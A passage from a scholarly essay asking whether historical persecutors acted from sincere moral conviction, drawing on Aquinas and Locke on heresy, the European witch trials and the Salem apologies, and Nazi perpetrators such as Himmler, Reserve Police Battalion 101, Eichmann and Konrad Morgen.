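Eight centuries later, Thomas Aquinas defended the death penalty that Augustine had been glad to avoid. New Advent's *Question 11. Heresy* gives his argument, from the *Summa Theologiae*, in English. Aquinas noted that rulers put forgers to death at once, though forgers only corrupt the money that supports life on earth. He thought heretics did something much worse by corrupting the faith that gives life to the soul, so rulers could justly execute them too. The Church, he wrote, is merciful and first warns the heretic twice. If he is still stubborn, it gives up hope of converting him and, for the sake of everyone else, excommunicates him and hands him to the secular court to be killed. Aquinas quoted St Jerome, who said that the fourth-century heretic Arius was "but one spark in Alexandria" until his flame laid waste the whole earth.

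The comparison with forgers is an argument about what heretics deserve, and it persuades only people who think forgers deserve to die. Aquinas gave a different argument about heretics who had repented and then relapsed. He wrote that charity means wanting what is good for other people, above all their eternal good, and that earthly goods, including life, matter only so far as they serve someone's salvation. If one man's life endangers the salvation of many, a charitable person would rather he lost it. The Church therefore let a relapsed heretic who repented again do penance, so that he might be saved, but did not protect him from execution.

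A simple calculation shows how powerful this reasoning is. Suppose that execution takes forty years of life from a heretic and that, if he lives, he has a one in a thousand chance of leading one neighbour to damnation. Even if damnation is no worse than a million years of misery, the expected harm of letting him live is a thousand years of misery, twenty-five times the forty years he loses by execution. If damnation lasts for ever, the expected harm is infinite however small the chance is, so no earthly punishment is too severe.

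But if a single soul outweighs any amount of earthly suffering, then only souls count, and persecution can lose souls as well as save them. Suppose burning one heretic stops five people from following him but disgusts six others so much that they leave the Church. By the same reasoning, charity forbids burning him. The horror of hell is therefore not enough to justify force, and most opponents of persecution believed in hell too. The argument also assumes that the persecutor knows which beliefs lead to hell, that force saves more souls than it loses, and that one may kill a person for the benefit of others.

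Aquinas did not think that saving a soul always justified coercion. In the preceding question, he argued that Christians should not force Jews and pagans to believe, because belief is an act of the will, but that heretics could be made to keep their promise because they had accepted the faith. He drew this distinction even though a pagan's soul is in as much danger as a heretic's. So he thought that some people had a claim not to be coerced, even for the sake of eternal life, and that heretics had given up this claim.

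### Castellio, Locke and Proast

On 27 October 1553 the government of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician who had denied the Trinity. John Calvin, the city's leading reformer, helped bring the prosecution and defended the sentence in print. Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel, responded in 1554 with *Concerning Heretics*, a collection of writings against killing heretics, which he published under a false name. He wrote that after much inquiry he could find no meaning for the word "heretic" except a person with whom we disagree. Someone considered orthodox in one city was a heretic in the next. Because Christians had argued for centuries about the Trinity and predestination, Castellio inferred that the truth about them could not be as plain as the truth that there is one God.

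Castellio challenged the persecutor's claim to know which doctrine was true. If Calvin might have been wrong about the Trinity, then burning Servetus might have suppressed the doctrine that people needed for salvation, so executing a heretic risked eternal loss just as sparing him did. Castellio also rejected the idea that killing could serve a doctrine at all. "To kill a man is not to defend a doctrine", he wrote in a reply to Calvin that was not printed until 1612.

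When John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* appeared in 1689, English clergy still regularly preached on Augustine's favourite text, "compel them to come in", according to Goldie's *Locke on Religious Toleration*. Proast's *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690) laid out Locke's best-known argument in steps. There is one true religion, and nobody can be saved by it without believing it. Reason and argument produce belief, but outward force cannot. Force is therefore useless for saving souls, so nobody has a right to use it for that purpose.

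Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, agreed that a beating cannot convince anyone, but he denied that force is useless. He thought most people take their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, grow fond of it because it is theirs, and refuse to hear anything against it. Penalties could put "Thorns and Briars" in their path and make them stop to ask whether they were on the right road. Force could therefore help "indirectly and at a distance", by getting people to consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Augustine's converts had described their own experience in much the same way.

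Proast was probably right that Locke's argument failed as it stood. Locke answered him in three further letters, and Tate finds that Locke abandoned the argument from the nature of belief while keeping others. One of these was that every ruler thinks his own religion is the true one, so a rule that allows force on behalf of the true religion will in practice allow it on behalf of every ruler's religion. Since most of these religions are false, much of that force will push people toward false ones.

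Yet Proast's defence of force did not extend to burning heretics, which by his own reasoning was likely to lose souls. He called it a "manifest Absurdity" to take men's lives in order to make them Christians. He thought cruelty usually had the opposite effect, because victims concluded that so brutal a religion must be false, and spectators came to admire people who would suffer so much for their beliefs.

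Locke also doubted that the persecutors were sincere. In a passage that Proast quoted and endorsed, he said it would be hard to persuade sensible people that a man who "with dry Eyes, and satisfaction of mind" hands his brother to the executioner really wants to save that brother from hell. This is a fair test for someone who claims to burn a heretic for the heretic's own good, but not for Aquinas, who defended executing stubborn heretics to protect others. A judge may likewise sentence a murderer calmly and still believe in the sentence. As a second test, Locke pointed out that zealous persecutors tolerated many adulterers and cheats in their own congregations, although Scripture says that such people will not enter heaven either. A defender of Aquinas could reply that heresy spreads from person to person, but so does cheating. If a church hunted down only the errors that challenged its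 authority, there is reason to suspect that authority was its real concern.

### The witch trials

The authorities punished heretics for beliefs they actually held, but courts condemned people as witches for things they had not done, such as flying to meetings with the Devil or ruining harvests by magic. In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) estimate that European courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft between about 1520 and 1700 and executed half of them. Three-fifths of the prosecutions took place between 1560 and 1630, and more than half took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg.

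Ordinary people had believed in witches for centuries, and for most of that time the Church restrained them. Churchmen of the early Middle Ages generally dismissed stories of women flying by night as delusions, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. Around 1400, theologians began to teach that witches were real and had made pacts with Satan. They came to see a witch as a member of a conspiracy against Christendom, rather than just a bad neighbour who cursed people. In 1487 the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", a guide for judges on how to find, question and convict witches.

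Lawyers treated witchcraft as an "exceptional crime", to which the ordinary rules of proof did not apply. Since nobody could witness a pact with the Devil, judges relied on confessions and used torture to get them. In the Pays de Vaud in Switzerland, torturers pinched suspects with red-hot tongs and hoisted them by the arms as many as nine times. Interrogators also demanded the names of other witches, so one confession led to several more arrests, and the new suspects confessed too. A judge who already sincerely believed in the conspiracy would have taken each new confession as confirmation.

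The procedure could kill even people who had helped carry it out. ProSocial World describes the trials around Trier, where Dietrich Flade, an eager witch-hunter, was himself burned at the stake in 1589. In the small territory of the nearby abbey of St Maximin, witch-hunters killed about 500 people, a fifth of the population. It is hard to see why anyone pursuing his own advantage would have let the trials go so far.

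A few insiders saw that the evidence of witchcraft was unreliable. Alonso de Salazar Frías was one of three inquisitors who tried accused witches from the Basque country at Logroño in 1610. Afterwards he travelled through the region and took statements from some 1,800 people, most of them children, who said that they or others were witches. He checked their stories against one another and against physical evidence, and reported that he had found no proof of any act of witchcraft. He wrote that there had been no witches until people began to talk and write about them. The Spanish Inquisition adopted his recommendations in 1614 and almost entirely stopped executing people for witchcraft. In Germany, the Jesuit Friedrich Spee, who had ministered to condemned prisoners, argued in an anonymous book of 1631 that torture could make anyone confess to witchcraft. Both men worked within institutions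 that accepted witchcraft as real, so other officials could have asked the same questions. Most did not, which may show negligence but does not show that they secretly knew the charges were false.

### What the Salem judge and jurors admitted

Few witch-hunters said they had been wrong. The main exceptions come from Massachusetts, where in 1692 a special court at Salem hanged nineteen people, and officers crushed another, Giles Corey, under stones because he refused to plead. In much of the testimony, known as "spectral" evidence, witnesses swore that the spirit of the accused, invisible to everyone else, had pinched or choked them. The court hanged people who insisted they were innocent but spared those who confessed. The governor closed the court in October.

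The colony held a day of fasting on 14 January 1697, partly because of the trials. Samuel Sewall, one of the judges, stood up in his Boston church while the minister read out his statement, in which he wished to take the "blame and shame" of the court's work and asked pardon of other people and of God. His diary shows that he had been thinking about the loss of two children in 1696, one of them stillborn, and that he took such deaths as blows from God. The day after the second death, his son recited a verse from Matthew's gospel about condemning the guiltless, and it reminded Sewall "awfully" of Salem.

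Twelve men who had served as jurors signed an apology of their own at about the same time. They feared that they had helped, "ignorantly and unwittingly", to bring the guilt of innocent blood on themselves and their people. They wrote that they had lacked knowledge and had accepted evidence they now thought too weak to justify taking anyone's life. They said they would not do such a thing again on such grounds "for the whole world".

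These statements are better evidence of sincerity than the conquerors' wills. Lucas Martínez Vegazo swore in Peru that he had believed his war was just, but he was defending both his conduct and his estate. Sewall and the jurors confessed in public, among the families of the people they had killed, and gave up the claim that they had done justice. If they had known in 1692 that the prisoners were innocent, then pleading ignorance would have meant lying to God on a day of repentance, and they expected God to punish lies.

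Those who apologised for the Salem witch trials still had some reason to shade the truth, because "we were deluded" is easier to confess than "we were afraid to object". They also had warnings at the time. Nathaniel Saltonstall, one of the judges, left the court early because he disliked its proceedings. In June 1692, a group of Boston ministers advised the judges not to convict on spectral evidence alone, though they also urged vigorous prosecution. William Stoughton, the chief judge, never apologised.

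In 1697 the jurors still believed in witches, blamed their mistake on "the powers of darkness", and held much the same values as in 1692. Their opinion of the evidence had changed, and that was enough to make them regret what they had done. By the test that separates factual errors from value errors, theirs was factual. Their case is therefore close to C. S. Lewis's remark that the reason we do not execute witches is that we do not believe in them. The jurors are among the best historical examples for the existence claim, provided that they could not fairly have been expected to see through the evidence sooner.

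### Did persecution serve the persecutors?

Some scholars explain persecution by what the persecutors gained. R. I. Moore's *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987) is the best-known account of this kind for the Middle Ages. Moore noticed that between about 950 and 1250 the authorities of western Europe began to persecute heretics, Jews and lepers in similar ways and to say similar things about them, though the groups had very little in common. He concluded that the cause must lie with the persecutors, whom he identified as the clerks, the literate men who staffed the growing governments of kings and bishops. He argued that the clerks extended their power by defining and pursuing the enemies of Christian society, and that this also helped them against rivals for influence at court, including educated Jews. Moore rejected the idea that they had merely given way to popular hatred.

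Other medievalists have replied that Moore made persecution look more uniform than it was and gave too little weight to religious conviction. The dispute intensified when his *The War on Heresy* (2012) argued that the Cathars, the supposed counter-church of southern France, were largely a creation of the churchmen who hunted them. Historians such as Peter Biller still think the sect existed. Even if Moore is right, the inquisitors were not necessarily frauds. Like the witch-hunters, they may have found the organisation they expected because their questions led people to describe it.

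Leeson and Russ offer an economic explanation for the witch trials. Before the Reformation, the Catholic Church had almost no competition, and it suppressed the few rivals it had with crusades and inquisitions. Once princes protected Protestants, it could no longer do this in much of Europe, so both sides had to attract followers instead. In their theory, witch trials were a form of advertising, in which a church showed a frightened public that it could protect them from Satan. That would explain why courts mostly tried members of their own church, since the aim was to win followers rather than to remove competitors.

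Leeson and Russ tested the theory on records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. No figures exist for the number of Catholics and Protestants in each place, so they used 424 battles from the wars of religion to measure how fiercely the churches competed. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country in a decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried for witchcraft. When they compared each country only with itself over time, and allowed for trends that affected every country, the figure fell to about 3 per cent. Trials had no significant connection with battles fought one or two decades later, as one would expect if competition caused the trials. Bad weather, a popular rival explanation, had no significant effect, and the results for low incomes and weak government were mixed.

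Battles are a rough measure of competition for believers, and the totals for individual countries show how much they leave unexplained.

| Country | Religious battles | People tried for witchcraft | People tried per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 104 | 16,474 | 1,373 |
| England | 65 | 1,197 | 326 |
| Netherlands | 54 | 369 | 246 |
| Scotland | 32 | 3,563 | 5,090 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 9,796 | 9,796 |
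| Finland | none listed | 710 | 3,550 |

Switzerland was religiously divided, so its few battles may only show that battles are a poor measure. Finland is a harder case for the theory because it was firmly Lutheran but still had many trials. The timing also fits less well than it first appears. Trials peaked around 1590 and 1610, but the fighting died down between about 1585 and 1615. Leeson and Russ call these years a religious "cold war", which is reasonable, but it means that a peak in trials can support the theory whether or not anyone was fighting. Spain is also a difficult case because, although Leeson and Russ argue that its Church had no need to advertise, the Inquisition also had Salazar's report, which gave it a reason to doubt the evidence.

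Most historians treat religious rivalry as a minor cause, as Leeson and Russ acknowledge. These historians usually favor a combination of causes, including the new demonology, the printing press, unsupervised local courts, and hunger. The statistical evidence suggests that they have underrated rivalry, but it does not show that rivalry is the whole explanation.

### Interested institutions and sincere people

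Competition between churches can explain why they acted in 1600 on a belief in witches that they had not acted on in 1300, even if the clergy sincerely held that belief. The theory requires the public to believe in witches, but it leaves open whether the bishops and judges did too. Similarly, a hospital may open a heart clinic because a rival across town has one, and its surgeons can still believe in the operations they perform. In an article for a general audience, Leeson (2017) asks what point there would have been in trying witches when the Church had nothing to gain from it, which makes the clergy sound more cynical than the theory requires.

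Some of the pressure for witch trials came from believers with no market share to protect. At Christmas 1628 the Protestants of Wertheim petitioned their count to try more witches, because Bamberg and Würzburg were "beginning to uproot this weed", and the count agreed. The petitioners seem simply to have been frightened and to have wanted the protection their Catholic neighbours were getting, though Leeson and Russ read the episode as one church responding to another's success.

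Leeson makes a more troubling suggestion in an article for VoxEU. The Church had denied that witches existed until about 1400, and he remarks that "even the existence of witches, it seems, is influenced by competition". If churchmen persuaded themselves that witches were real because the belief was useful, their sincerity was closer to self-deception than to honest error. That could be true of some of the people who first changed the doctrine. It is much less likely of a judge two centuries later, who had learned about witches as a child, read about them in scholarly books and heard prisoners confess. He could believe the doctrine without sharing whatever interests had shaped it.

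Leeson and Russ count Salem as a case of Puritan ministers competing for congregants. Some of the ministers may have been doing that, but it doesn't explain why the jurors, who had no congregations to win, voted to hang their neighbours.

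## Did Nazi perpetrators act from conscience?

Unlike the Salem jurors, who confessed after the killing had stopped, Heinrich Himmler defended mass murder while it was still going on, before men who had helped to carry it out. Himmler led the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps and directed the murder of Europe's Jews. On 4 October 1943 he spoke for several hours to senior SS officers at a hotel in Posen, now Poznań in Poland. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* quotes his rule that an SS man must be honest, decent, loyal and comradely to people of his own blood "and to nobody else". He told them that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he cared only whether they finished the ditch.

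He then turned to the extermination of the Jews, which he said they would discuss openly once and never in public. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. In his account, they had gone through this and "remained decent", apart from a few cases of human weakness, and it had made them hard. He called it a page of glory that nobody would ever write.

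Two days later he told the Nazi Party's regional leaders why he had ordered the killing of children too. He said he had not considered himself justified in killing the men and then letting their children grow up to take revenge on German children.

### Himmler, Huckleberry Finn and Jonathan Edwards

Williams cited *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett 1974), which discusses Himmler, for real examples of sincere Nazis. Bennett calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles. He allows that someone may accept such principles sincerely and find them as hard to live up to as good ones, often because of sympathy. By sympathy he means every kind of fellow feeling, such as pity for a person in pain. It is a feeling rather than a judgement about what one ought to do, so it can conflict with any morality, good or bad. For example, a mother is right to act against her sympathy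 when she hands her screaming child to a doctor.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps a slave named Jim escape down the Mississippi. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience torments him, because he has learned to think of helping Jim as robbing Jim's owner, who never harmed Huck. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to give Jim up and says the man is white. Bennett points out that Huck has no argument for doing this. All the reasons he can think of favour betraying Jim, and he concludes he is too weak to do right.

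Bennett thinks Himmler had the same kind of conflict but followed his bad morality. Himmler wanted his men to become neither "heartless ruffians" nor nervous wrecks. When Felix Kersten, who treated him for stomach pains, protested against the destruction of the Jews, Himmler supposedly answered that greatness had to step over dead bodies and that this would be a great burden for him. Bennett writes, "This, I submit, is the language of morality". He also accepts Kersten's view that Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions came from a divided mind.

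Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian, seems to have avoided the conflict between principle and sympathy by having little sympathy to begin with. He preached that sinners deserved eternal torment and that the saved would watch it from heaven without pity, since God had none. Bennett thinks this morality was worse than Himmler's, though Edwards himself tormented nobody. Bennett advises people to test their principles against their sympathies, but not to give way to sympathy every time. He thinks it was right to fight Nazi Germany despite the ghastly things the war involved.

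Bennett also supposes that some of the churchmen who had heretics tortured must have suffered as Himmler did. He gives no evidence for this, so his argument depends on Himmler. If Bennett has read him correctly, Himmler is close to a clear case of sincere wrongdoing, because his health suffered from doing what he thought was right.

### How much Himmler's words are worth

The most vivid evidence comes from Kersten, a masseur whose memoirs present him as a rescuer of Himmler's victims. He did help get some prisoners released. But in 1972 the Dutch historian Louis de Jong concluded that Kersten had invented one of the greatest feats he claimed, talking Himmler out of deporting the entire Dutch population.

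*Moral Delusion* (1981), a reply to Bennett, draws on the same memoirs by Kersten to portray a much less principled Himmler. When Kersten pleaded for Jews, Himmler kept answering that Hitler would have him hanged, and he claimed to have protested against the order to exterminate them. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who introduced the memoirs, relates Himmler's remark that Kersten massaged a life out of him with every rub, an odd joke for a moral zealot to make. The memoirs are the best evidence that Himmler's conscience troubled him, but anyone who relies on them must also accept that he feared Hitler and gave away lives in return for relief from pain.

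Himmler gave the Posen speech in October 1943, when Germany was losing the war. Evans argues in *Ordinary Germans and the ‘Final Solution’* that Himmler's speeches of this period were partly meant to remind party leaders and generals that they were accomplices, so that they would fight to the end. Praising his listeners would have served that purpose whether or not he believed the praise. Still, he could have talked only about the revenge they would face if they lost. He seems to have thought that SS officers wanted to hear that they were decent men, which suggests that at least some of them cared about being decent.

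Bennett's claim that Himmler kept his sympathies alive is less convincing. In the speech, Himmler pitied the killers for what they had been through but showed no pity for the people they killed. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke 2020) helps explain how this could happen, although it is about Huck. When Jim says he will have his children stolen out of slavery if he cannot buy them, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a man he has never met, and not for the children. Near the end of the novel, he helps Tom Sawyer turn Jim's captivity into a three-week game. They fill Jim's cabin with rats, which bite him, and hide a piece of a candlestick in his food, which mashes his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well the candlestick worked.

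Clarke concludes that Huck's principles often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies cannot reliably correct his principles. If this is also true of real people, Himmler may not have had to overcome much sympathy for his victims. He pitied the people he believed he should care about, so he was more like Edwards's unpitying saints than like Huck in the canoe.

According to Peter Longerich's biography, as summarised in *The Subjective Dimension of Nazism* (Föllmer, 2013), Himmler wanted personal power as well as a pure race. Before the war, his main obsessions were homosexuality and the Catholic Church, and Jews became important to him only later. He insisted on decency but claimed higher reasons for denying it to Germany's supposed enemies. He probably did believe that the killing was justified, but it is much more doubtful that he had the tormented conscience that Bennett attributes to him.

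### Koonz's Nazi conscience

Himmler's listeners had already heard that they owed decency only to their own people. Koonz (2003), in *The Nazi Conscience*, argues that Nazi writers spread this idea among ordinary Germans in the six years before the war, as part of a moral outlook with its own account of virtue. In her view, conscience determines both what people may do and to whom they may do it. Nazi writers praised self-sacrifice and condemned selfishness, but only within the *Volk*, the German people understood as an ethnic community.

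*The Nazi Conscience* sets out four assumptions behind this outlook. A people is like an organism, which grows and can die, so its members must make sacrifices to keep it alive. Each people has its own values, and no values hold for everyone. A conquering people is justified in attacking the inhabitants of the land it takes if doing so serves its long-term advantage. A government has the right to strip even assimilated citizens of legal protection because of their ancestry.

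Koonz finds counterparts to all but the last of these outside Germany. L. Frank Baum, later the author of *The Wizard of Oz*, called in a South Dakota newspaper for the "total annihilation" of the remaining Native Americans, and people still thought of him as a man of good will. But the Jews of Germany spoke the same language as their neighbours, had fought beside them in the First World War and often married Christians, so it took years of work to persuade Germans that Jews were aliens.

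Much of this work did not look like propaganda. Koonz studied academic research, documentary films, popular magazines, textbooks, slide lectures, exhibitions and jokes. Such material is better evidence of what Germans were told than of what they believed. Föllmer reports a similar complaint about other historians who stress the appeal of the racial community. Critics say these historians take Nazi rhetoric at face value and forget how much the regime relied on force.

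Alfons Heck, a member of the Hitler Youth, saw the secret police take away his best friend, Heinz, in 1940. He recalled thinking that it was a misfortune that Heinz was Jewish, not that it was terrible to arrest Jews, and he accepted the deportation as just. He liked Heinz as Huck Finn liked Jim, but this did not change what he thought was right. Albert Speer, Hitler's chief architect, used to pass crowds of miserable people at a Berlin railway station. He sensed that something grim was going on and chose not to think about it. His response looks more like affected ignorance than sincerity, since people have little reason to look away from something they are sure is right.

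In *Distortions of Normativity*, the philosophers Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) propose that morality in the Third Reich became distorted in its "social articulation", roughly the way a society turns general ideas such as duty and decency into particular expectations. They think abstract moral reasoning would not have been enough to correct the false picture that several of the front-line perpetrators they discuss had of themselves as moral people.

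### The offer at Józefów

Heck was a boy who approved of a deportation. Historians studying the thoughts of men who did the killing have relied heavily on the records of one unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101 from Hamburg, which had about 500 men. Zangwill writes in *Perpetrator Motivation* that between 1942 and 1944 they killed around 40,000 Jews and sent as many more to the death camps. West German investigators later interrogated 210 of the men.

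*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses these interrogations to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre. The men were an unlikely choice to carry it out. Their average age was 39, most were working-class, and only about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. They had grown up before Hitler came to power and came mainly from one of the least Nazified cities in Germany.

On 13 July 1942 they drove to the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that he did not like his orders. The orders were to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said it might help to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany.

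Then Trapp offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. After Trapp told the captain to be quiet, ten or twelve others followed. They turned in their rifles and waited for other work. During the day more men asked their superiors to release them, lingered around the trucks or deliberately missed. The rest kept shooting until dusk. In his later book *Ordinary Men*, Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the battalion avoided shooting.

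Those who refused suffered little for it. One got extra guard duty and no promotion. A lieutenant who would not take part in any action against Jews got a transfer home to Hamburg, where he was promoted.

When the investigators asked the shooters why they had not accepted Trapp's offer, many said they had not heard it or could not remember it. A few were franker. One said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward, while another said it had been cowardly to go along. A third said he had not thought about it at the time and only began to consider years later that it had been wrong. The men who had refused had less to lose. One was a craftsman with his own business who did not want a career in the police. The lieutenant also owned a business, and he added that he had known many Jews through it.

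Hardly any of the men mentioned antisemitism, and their interrogators rarely asked about it. Browning declines to draw any conclusion from this silence. The men had a legal reason to avoid the subject, since West German courts could treat racial hatred as a base motive, which made a killing murder.

These answers mostly describe ambition and the fear of looking weak, and few describe a man following his conscience. Psychologists later tried to isolate such pressures in experiments on obedience. The man who gave it no thought was not a hypocrite, but he was not fully sincere either, because he does not seem to have acted on a belief that the shooting was right.

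The motives of the men who dropped out are just as hard to determine. One told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and could not shoot. He may have believed, like Huck, that he lacked the strength to do his duty. Or he may have thought the order was monstrous, but said he was weak because he knew an officer would accept that more readily than an accusation.

### Goldhagen reads the same records

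Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, studied the same interrogations and concluded that the killers believed in what they were doing. His book *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) started a bitter dispute, part of which appears in *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen argues that a violent antisemitism had been common sense in Germany since the nineteenth century. In his account, most Germans thought that Jews were powerful, malevolent and responsible for the country's troubles, so when the state began to kill Jews, the men it sent to do the killing thought it just and necessary.

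He points out that the regime never executed or imprisoned a German for refusing to kill Jews. A member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that officers had to leave some behind. Another said that photographs of the operations hung on a wall and anyone could order copies. A man from another battalion told investigators it had not occurred to him that his orders could be unjust. He had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals who had caused Germany's decline after the First World War.

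Of Goldhagen's cases, the hardest to explain as obedience is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Yet during the three-week march the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

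The killers' cruelty is powerful evidence of hatred, but weaker evidence of conscience. A guard can hate a prisoner and enjoy beating her without believing that the beating is right. Goldhagen treats the killers' cruelty and their belief in the justice of the genocide as products of the same antisemitism, so he says little about how a person could have one without the other. Himmler, however, thought that cruelty ruined good SS men.

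Browning replied that Goldhagen's method had determined his answer in advance. Goldhagen left out any testimony in which a perpetrator excused himself, unless other evidence supported it. This rule excludes testimony like that of a policeman who first told his interrogators he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later he returned uninvited and described how at Józefów he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the woods and vomited. He said he wanted to unburden his conscience.

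Browning also used the testimony of a witness who had no reason to protect the killers. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police station in the Belorussian town of Mir. Three of the station's thirteen policemen never joined in killing Jews, and nobody bothered them about it. The second in command was an enthusiastic sadist. Others took part, but Rufeisen had the impression that they preferred not to discuss it and saw it as dirty work, which they did not think of fighting partisans. If his impression was correct, these men killed Jews without believing that it was right.

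Not every massacre required antisemitism. In January 1943 a group of Battalion 101's policemen were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German colleague. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, burned the village down and returned to the cinema. Browning adds that fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism, served in the battalion and apparently behaved like everyone else. But his only evidence for this is one detailed witness and the fact that two of the Luxembourgers wrote accounts of their service that never mention Jews.

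Browning has the stronger argument about the battalion as a whole. But the existence claim needs only one man like the policeman who believed the propaganda. He had some reason not to make this up, since admitting antisemitism could hurt him in court, though "I believed what they told me" is also an excuse. If he was telling the truth, his error was largely factual, as the philosopher Lothar Fritze thinks Nazi errors generally were. That would make him unlike R. M. Hare's imagined fanatic, who would persist even if he himself turned out to be Jewish.

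### Structures and beliefs

Some historians doubt that the killers' beliefs explain much. In an interview, Hans Mommsen (1997) said that ideologues such as the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, did not produce the Holocaust, and that the regime needed people who were not guided mainly by ideology to carry it out. Nazi leaders competed with one another, had no forum to settle their differences, and appealed to conflicting orders from Hitler. They kept creating emergencies and responding with harsher measures, a process Mommsen calls "cumulative radicalization".

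Mommsen gives the example of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations. He says that about 80 per cent of Eichmann's work originally concerned resettling ethnic Germans in the conquered east, and only 10 per cent concerned the Jews. The resettlement failed almost completely, and killing the Jews became a substitute for everything else the planners had hoped to achieve. By then the perpetrators had grown used to murder and no longer reflected on it.

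Mommsen does not deny that racism and nationalism drove the SS. His account is compatible with sincere belief, much as competition between churches is compatible with sincere belief in witches. But it suggests that many people joined in for other reasons and adopted whatever beliefs they needed as they went along. Beliefs acquired this way may still be sincere, though there is more reason to suspect self-deception.

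### Eichmann and Morgen

Hannah Arendt wrote about Eichmann's 1961 trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). He said that he had tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy, and gave a roughly correct account of its central principle, that one should act only on rules that could be laws for everyone. He admitted that he had stopped once he was carrying out the Final Solution, the Nazis' murder of the Jews. Arendt thought that he had put Hitler's will in the place of Kant's universal law. He said that he would have had a bad conscience only if he had disobeyed his orders. When Himmler tried to stop the killing late in 1944, Eichmann carried on. Arendt took even this as a sign of conscience, since Himmler was defying Hitler's will, which Eichmann regarded as law. She saw Eichmann as a man who talked in clichés and could not think from anyone else's point of view.

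Her portrait relies heavily on what Eichmann said when he was on trial for his life. Bettina Stangneth, a German philosopher, studied what he wrote and said in the 1950s, when he was living among other Nazis in Argentina. Her *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) describes a committed and self-confident antisemite. In recorded interviews in 1957, he told the journalist Willem Sassen that the Nazis would have fulfilled their duty if they had killed all of the more than ten million Jews they had counted in Europe, and his only regret was that they had not.

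In the Argentina recordings, Eichmann had no judge to placate. He was showing off to admirers and would have lost their respect if he had expressed remorse, but he did not need to go as far as he did. If the recordings reflect what he really thought, he is a better example of sincerity than the thoughtless official Arendt described, whose main belief was that he should do as he was told.

The case of Konrad Morgen, an SS judge, shows how seriously some SS men took their own code. At Posen, Himmler had claimed a moral right to kill the Jews but denied that any SS man had the right to take even a cigarette from them. Morgen investigated corruption in the concentration camps and found that officers who stole from prisoners also murdered them to hide it. He brought charges against Karl Koch, a former commandant of Buchenwald. An SS court condemned Koch to death, and the SS shot him in April 1945.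 Morgen also pursued Maximilian Grabner, head of the political department at Auschwitz, for killing some 2,000 prisoners without authority, but that trial never reached a verdict.

Elsewhere in Auschwitz the SS was gassing people by the hundreds of thousands. Morgen knew this because he had toured the gas chambers, but he believed that Hitler had ordered the killing and that no court could therefore prosecute it. After the war he said that it had horrified him and that he had used the prosecutions open to him to obstruct it. It was in his interest to say this in 1946, but prosecuting senior SS officers took courage, and he would hardly have done it if he cared nothing for justice. His case is weak evidence that anyone thought the genocide right, but better evidence that a person could have a conscience about theft and unauthorised murder while serving the organisation that carried out the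 genocide.

### Why hide a page of glory?

The killers took great trouble to hide what they were doing, which is strange if they believed it was right. Himmler's handwritten notes for the Posen speech refer to the "evacuation" of the Jews, but on the recording he says "extermination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Himmler's Pleasure at Killing of Jews Exhibited in Document*. Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors* tells of a scholar who examined tens of thousands of Nazi documents before finding the word "killing", in an edict about dogs. Himmler even made the SS statistician Richard Korherr remove "special treatment", already a euphemism, from his report on the progress of the genocide.

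The Nazis also destroyed physical evidence of the murders. Special units dug up mass graves and burned the bodies, and in late 1943 the SS dismantled several death camps. Lozowick describes Eichmann's staff burning documents in Berlin in April 1945.

The philosopher Berel Lang takes such concealment to show that the Nazis knew they were doing wrong. His *Act and idea in the Nazi genocide* also treats the Nazis' language as part of a systematic effort to dehumanise the Jews. Evans reaches a similar conclusion from the Posen speech. He asks why the history books would never be allowed to mention the extermination if Himmler and his listeners had not regarded it as a crime, though a necessary one.

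One reply is that people hide what they expect others to condemn, even if they don't condemn it themselves. Germans who sheltered Jews also lied to the police and burned letters, though they had nothing to be ashamed of. The Nazis had several practical reasons for secrecy. According to Yad Vashem's *Deceptive Definitions*, phrases such as "resettlement to the east" kept victims from panicking or rebelling. In December 1942 the Allies promised to punish the murderers. Mommsen thinks Hitler avoided being publicly linked to the killing because he knew Germans would strongly dislike it. Himmler complained at Posen that every German had one decent Jew he wanted to spare.

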